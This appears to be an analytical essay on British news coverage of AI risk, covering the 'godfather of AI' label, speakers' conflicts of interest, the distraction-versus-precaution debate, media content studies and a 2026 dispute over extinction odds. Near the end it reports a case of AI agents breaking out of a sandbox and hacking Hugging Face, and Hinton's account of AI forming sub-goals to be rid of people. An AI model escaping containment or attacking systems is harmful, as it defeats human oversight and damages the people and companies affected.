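A newspaper or website has only a few words to explain why readers should care what Geoffrey Hinton thinks. "Computer scientist" is accurate but describes thousands of people. "Godfather of AI" identifies him as someone who helped create the technology, which is true and relevant, since his knowledge of neural networks gives him a better basis than most people for judging what these networks might learn to do. Academic institutions also find the label useful. *The Godfather in Conversation*, an interview published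 by Hinton's own university, the University of Toronto, introduces him as the man "known as the Godfather of AI".

The plural "godfathers" can also keep readers from assuming that experts agree. In the extinction-statement article, Hinton and Bengio support the statement, but the sentence after the label reports that LeCun thinks such warnings are overblown. He had tweeted that the usual reaction among AI researchers was "face palming". Readers who know that three winners of the same prize disagree have to look for reasons. This requires an article to include all three men's views, which the Hinton article does not.

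### The case against it

Readers can't tell from the label what its holders are experts in. Hinton himself told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not policy, and that governments were responsible for making sure AI didn't go rogue. Yet the same article reports his views on a pause and on competition with China, which are policy questions. Someone who understands how a neural network learns may know little about export controls or the Chinese government's intentions.

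Forecasting is another separate skill. Before 2023, Hinton thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he then cut his estimate sharply. According to Kahn, LeCun predicted in June 2023 that developers would almost completely abandon large language models within a few years. In late 2026 the leading AI companies still rely on them. These are only two predictions, and changing one's mind can show good judgement. But they suggest that helping to invent a technology does not make someone reliable about how fast it will develop, and the disputes over extinction depend heavily on that speed.

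The label also hides other people's work. In *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disputed ACM's justification for the award point by point, including who deserved credit for backpropagation, the method by which a network works backwards from its errors to adjust its weights. Hinton co-wrote a famous 1986 paper on it, but Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematical technique in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. Hinton has called reports that he invented backpropagation "completely wrong", according to Analytics India Magazine. He described his main contribution as showing how networks could use it to learn distributed representations, in which many units together encode a concept. He and Schmidhuber nevertheless quarrelled over the wider history.

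LeCun has attracted similar complaints. In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus objected to a Wall Street Journal headline that presented LeCun as a lone genius, and argued that others had made many of LeCun's criticisms of language models long before he did. Marcus is a prominent critic of language models himself, so he has a stake in who gets the credit.

"Godfather" is also a male word, and Renieris is the only woman among the fourteen people in the table. The label did not cause this imbalance. The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys' club* cites a 2018 study in which women made up 12% of 4,000 researchers published at leading AI conferences. But a reporter who starts with the three godfathers starts with three men, and the omission of Gebru and Mitchell from the Hinton story suggests that this can lead to women being overlooked.

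### What readers learned about the speakers' interests

The pause-letter article that News Sniffer tracked gives the fullest account of anyone's interests. It reports that Musk owned Twitter, ran Tesla, advised the institute behind the letter and had co-founded OpenAI, whose current direction he had criticised. It also notes that Tesla's driving functions use AI. Readers had enough information to wonder whether Musk's feelings about OpenAI had influenced his support for a halt that would affect the company's next model.

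The extinction-statement article says less about the company heads who endorsed the warning. It gives Altman's and Hassabis's jobs and identifies Amodei as being from Anthropic, without explaining what Anthropic is. A warning about one's own product can be unusually credible, because it might frighten customers and invite regulation. It can also advertise the product's power, or encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller ones can't. The article mentions that OpenAI had suggested an international regulator for superintelligence and that Altman had discussed regulation with the prime minister, but it doesn't discuss how the executives' commercial interests might bear on their warning.

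LeCun made the second argument openly. At the Paris event, he said that companies supporting licences for very large models wanted to suppress competition from start-ups and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Kahn immediately pointed out that Meta had made many of its models freely available, so LeCun's position suited his employer too. The extinction-statement article describes LeCun as a New York University professor "who also works at Meta". This is accurate but understates his role there, since he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The headline of Vallance's June article is clearer, calling him a "Meta scientist".

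In the Warner interview, the BBC reports that Faculty AI described itself as OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers use its products safely. This disclosure is useful, but the article does not connect it to Warner's argument that businesses need safety to get value from AI. A company that sells safe installation has a reason to want customers to believe that argument, whether or not it is true. The article also mentions that the firm's "political connections have attracted scrutiny" without explaining what they were. Those connections were probably the interest readers most needed to understand, because Warner was advising the government on which systems to ban. Without an explanation, readers cannot judge the suspicion the wording raises.

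Hinton's interests get less attention. He told the BBC that his praise of Google would be "more credible if I don't work for Google", acknowledging that a salary can affect how people hear a speaker. The article does not mention that he had invested in Cohere, an AI company. The Associated Press report in Fortune does, and it also quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who dismissed talk of AI launching nuclear weapons as unproductive. The investment evidently did not stop Hinton from issuing warnings that Gomez disliked, so disclosing it might have made him more credible.

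The label and the conflicts of interest both continued after the 2023 articles. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" and blames them for depression among some teenagers. In Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026), he tells people to ignore company heads because they have "a vested interest" in promoting their products' power. LeCun had left Meta by then. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI company he founded, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*.

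## The British dispute over AI doom and hype in the news

Others had argued before LeCun that warnings of catastrophe help the companies that issue them. In June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, editors at the British science journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, called this "little short of reckless". They disagreed about public discussion of AI as much as about AI itself.

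### Extinction as a distraction

The *Nature* editors thought that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments feel they are in a race and want their companies to move fast, which increases investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editors also complained that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while most of the people AI affects have no part in it. They compared the talk to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the real issues.

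This argument does not require extinction to be impossible, so it is stronger than the one in a *Washington Post* article from the following week. That article, which Price also quotes, dismissed existential risk as "purely hypothetical", but a hypothetical risk can still justify precautions, which is why people insure their houses against fire.

The critics' argument is weakest on regulation. *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk helped companies avoid rules, whereas LeCun thought companies were using it to obtain rules that would hurt their smaller rivals. Both could be right if companies wanted strict licences for future systems and few restrictions on current products, but neither showed that they did.

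British policy partly supports the critics. The government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The critics had feared something like this. But ministers gave crime and national security as their priorities, rather than extinction, and nobody has shown that news coverage influenced the decision.

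### A small chance of an enormous loss

Price starts from the risk-management rule that "the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget the rule because it lacks a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and he proposes "big bang, low bar" as one.

The rule follows from comparing false positives, which are alarms about dangers that don't exist, with false negatives, which are failures to act on real ones. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors admit many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home one person who is having one could be fatal. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the side that risks the worse mistake has to prove its point. Price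 argues that if AI might kill eight billion people, those who want to set the worry aside need a much stronger case than those who want to examine it.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard of safety. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. He would treat that as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure covers a single flight while the AI figure would cover a whole technology. Still, a 5% chance of extinction would be 500,000 times greater, so it would be worrying even under a much more generous limit.

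Price anticipates the objection that nobody can calculate a probability for something that has never happened, and answers with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against launching, without data from large statistical trials, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. A rough estimate from people who knew the machine would have been much better than none. However, nobody in 2023 had designed an AGI, whereas the *Challenger* engineers, as Price admits, had designed the part that failed.

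Price also considers "Pascal's mugging", the problem that anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His case therefore depends on the experts who supplied those probabilities, and many sceptics reject their estimates. Price also has an interest in the dispute, as a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

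His criticism applies to reporters as well as journal editors. He says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss researchers such as Stuart Russell with the certainty that so large a risk requires. By that standard, the word "supposed" in Vallance's article on the extinction statement was a mistake. "More speculatively", in the article on the pause letter, is easier to defend because it leaves open whether the danger is real.

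But a risk that deserves investigation may not deserve a headline. A government can pay fifty people to study an unlikely catastrophe without alarming anyone, whereas a news story works by getting attention. False alarms can also kill people. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism after studying twelve children. British journalists often gave his claim about as much space as the evidence against it. Vaccination in England fell to about 80%, and measles later returned. Price's rule is persuasive as advice to regulators, but an editor also has to consider how readers will act on the story.

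### Covering both

Price's recommendation is less combative than his criticism of *Nature*. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them, and says that ignoring either would be like "tying one hand behind our back". He cites two researchers who study AI's effects on society, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, on path dependence, the idea that today's decisions can limit later choices.

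Recruitment software shows how this might work. A regulator that makes companies open their hiring tools to inspection has to employ people who can test AI systems, and it sets a precedent that companies can't refuse. Both the staff and the precedent would be useful if a far more powerful system arrived. Journalists can get a better story from connecting the two risks than from covering either alone, because the connection gives readers something to watch for now.

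Price accepts that time and money are limited and argues that a joined-up approach would waste less of both. That is sensible advice for a research centre, but it doesn't help an editor decide which of two stories should lead the bulletin.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

Researchers have measured AI coverage in several ways, and some of their results bear on the claim that extinction crowded out everything else.

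In the earliest British study of the subject, which predates the 2023 warnings, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute examined eight months of AI coverage from 2018 in six British outlets, including the BBC. They called the coverage "an industry-led debate". Nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. When *Nature* complained that executives were dominating the conversation, journalists had already been relying on companies for years, at first for good news about AI and later for warnings.

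Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins later studied 671 British news items about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023, the period in which the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) report in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that the pair sorted the headlines by theme and found no strong political polarisation. Because they looked only at headlines, their study is of little use for judging how any reporter handled the evidence in the articles.

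Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined the text of news articles more closely in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, the Guardian and the Daily Mail, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. They then used a language-processing program to label 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each described. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI images would be labelled a "warning", with the artists as the speaker.

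The share of articles containing at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became up to three times as common, though more than half of the later articles still had no such label. The researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences themselves. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud. But vague threats, which present AI as dangerous without specifying what it might do, also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the later sentences. The BBC's extinction-statement article had the same weakness.

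The year that Ryazanov and colleagues studied ended on 31 May 2023, so it covers the dates of the first four of Vallance's articles. They did not record reporters' names, so their study cannot show how Vallance compared with his colleagues. They do cite research showing that one reporter can write a substantial share of the coverage. Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman found that Cade Metz had written more than 200 of 3,098 AI articles published by four American and British outlets over 11 years.

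The most direct evidence on how often news articles mention extinction comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these articles, 50.6% mentioned societal harms such as lost jobs and political manipulation, 32.9% mentioned legal harms such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, and only 7.24% mentioned existential risk. The figure for existential risk was 9.0% in Europe, and about two-thirds of the European articles originally collected came from Britain.

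The instructions they gave the model mistakenly pair "existential threats" with a definition about unequal access to AI. The model seems to have classified items by the category's name instead. In a test against human judgements, it found 95% of the existential harms, but a quarter of the items it put in that category didn't belong there, so the true share may be somewhat below 7%.

These numbers are evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, because over nearly three years journalists wrote about jobs, deception and discrimination far more often than about extinction. But the count gives equal weight to a passing mention and a front-page headline. An average over 34 months could also hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction led the news, and ministers may remember those weeks better than the overall pattern.

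The six-country study by the same three researchers gives separate figures for Britain, based on 2,114 articles from 18 websites. Misuse, which includes disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, appeared in 38.0% of them, socioeconomic and environmental harm in 36.8%, and discrimination and toxic content in 21.2%. Failures of AI safety appeared in 18.9%, but that category combines loss of human control with ordinary unreliability, so it doesn't measure coverage of extinction risk. The Guardian published 38% of the British articles, followed by the Telegraph, the Independent and the Times. The BBC is not among the leading British sources that the researchers list, so the figures are a poor guide to its coverage. The two studies also use the same news database and cover the same period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

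Outlets' politics affected which dangers they covered. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% from left-wing ones. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues sorted only the American outlets by politics. The right-wing outlets' safety stories tended to concern mass harm or the loss of human control, while the left-wing outlets' stories were more about chatbots with weak safeguards. An American who read only one side's news could easily misunderstand what the other side meant by "AI safety".

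### False balance when experts are divided

The BBC has already learned about false balance from its science reporting. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed that reporting for the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body. He praised much of it but said an over-rigid idea of impartiality gave marginal opinions on subjects such as climate change too much attention. The problem continued in 2017, when Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor, falsely told Radio 4's *Today* programme that global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. Ofcom later ruled that the programme had broken broadcasting rules by failing to challenge him sufficiently.

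Climate change was the easier case because nearly all relevant scientists agreed that humans were warming the planet. To apply the same lesson to AI, an editor would first have to decide which side was marginal.

AI Impacts, whose 2022 survey had a low response rate, ran a larger one in 2023. It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. More than half thought several nearer dangers, including false information and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

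The same people therefore often worry about both extinction and present harms. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it very unlikely but may still find it alarming. A producer who looks for one guest to say that AI will kill everyone and another to call that nonsense would leave out this researcher and much of the profession.

An article should give each main position enough room to state its best reason and tell readers roughly how many experts hold it, rather than aim for equal time. The rest of the space should depend on the claim. Most of the researchers surveyed would reject a headline saying that AI will probably wipe out humanity, so a story about that claim should give the doubters more room. A story about whether the risk is worth investigating should give more room to those who think it is. The survey gives only rough proportions, because the people who replied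 may have been unusually worried or unusually interested. It also predates the systems of 2026.

### The argument over the odds in 2026

The dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and, in a post on X, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

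Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. *Nature*'s editors had accused the industry of the same kind of marketing three years earlier. That accusation is harder to believe of someone who has just resigned. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing trick and said that senior people spoke more cautiously to the press than in private. If so, reporters who relied on official interviews in 2023 may have heard a milder version of what some insiders believed.

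On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as saying that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". A fuller account in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which drew on Business Insider, adds that he said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He thought 1% would be foolishly low, and said that the danger might be ten years away or less. Within two days, this account had credited the "over 10%" figure to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

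That month Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figures were not based on science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarised in October. He now gave a range of 10% to 20% over the coming decades, but said he was not making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen, and pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang has an obvious interest, since he sells the chips that AI companies need, but he is right that the figure isn't a measurement, and Hinton's explanation nearly concedes this. A reporter who quotes "10%" should therefore include Hinton's admission that nobody knows how to calculate it, because the number alone looks like a research result.

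Hinton has also become clearer about how the danger might arise. His 2023 example for the BBC involved Vladimir Putin. His newer explanation, which Ma (2026) headlined *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, is that even without a bad actor, AI could develop sub-goals that make it want to be rid of people.

Some of the sceptics' technical arguments have held up better than others. Narayanan was right that AI was weak in 2023, but it has improved quickly since. Axios describes great leaps over the past year in AI's autonomy and its ability to hack and to speed up AI research. Hinton cited a recent case in which AI agents broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was far less serious than AI killing people, but it weakens LeCun's earlier argument that testing in sandboxes is a reason not to worry.

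LeCun had already raised a different objection in May 2026, four months before the argument over Hubinger's post. He told Axios that doom stories were depressing some teenagers, but cited no study. This is still a plausible near-term harm, and news coverage itself could cause it, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. Editors already report on suicide with care for vulnerable readers without pretending that it doesn't happen. They could cover the risk of extinction the same way, for instance by explaining what people are doing to reduce it.

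British coverage in November mixed alarm with mockery. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, a Channel 4 News article published after Anthropic's flotation, Kennedy (2026) calls the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "Doomer Dario" and says he is infamous for dire predictions. Kennedy also calls his warnings "astonishing admissions" and remarks that if the AI bubble bursts, investors can't complain that nobody told them. The nickname makes fun of Amodei, even though the headline treats Hinton's warning about much the same danger as serious.

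*Newsnight*, the Guardian and Channel 4 News had all interviewed Hinton within about ten weeks. Brennen and colleagues had found a similar concentration in earlier British and American coverage, where, according to Ryazanov and colleagues, the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Hundreds of other researchers could have told British audiences how they would estimate the risk or why they would refuse to estimate it.
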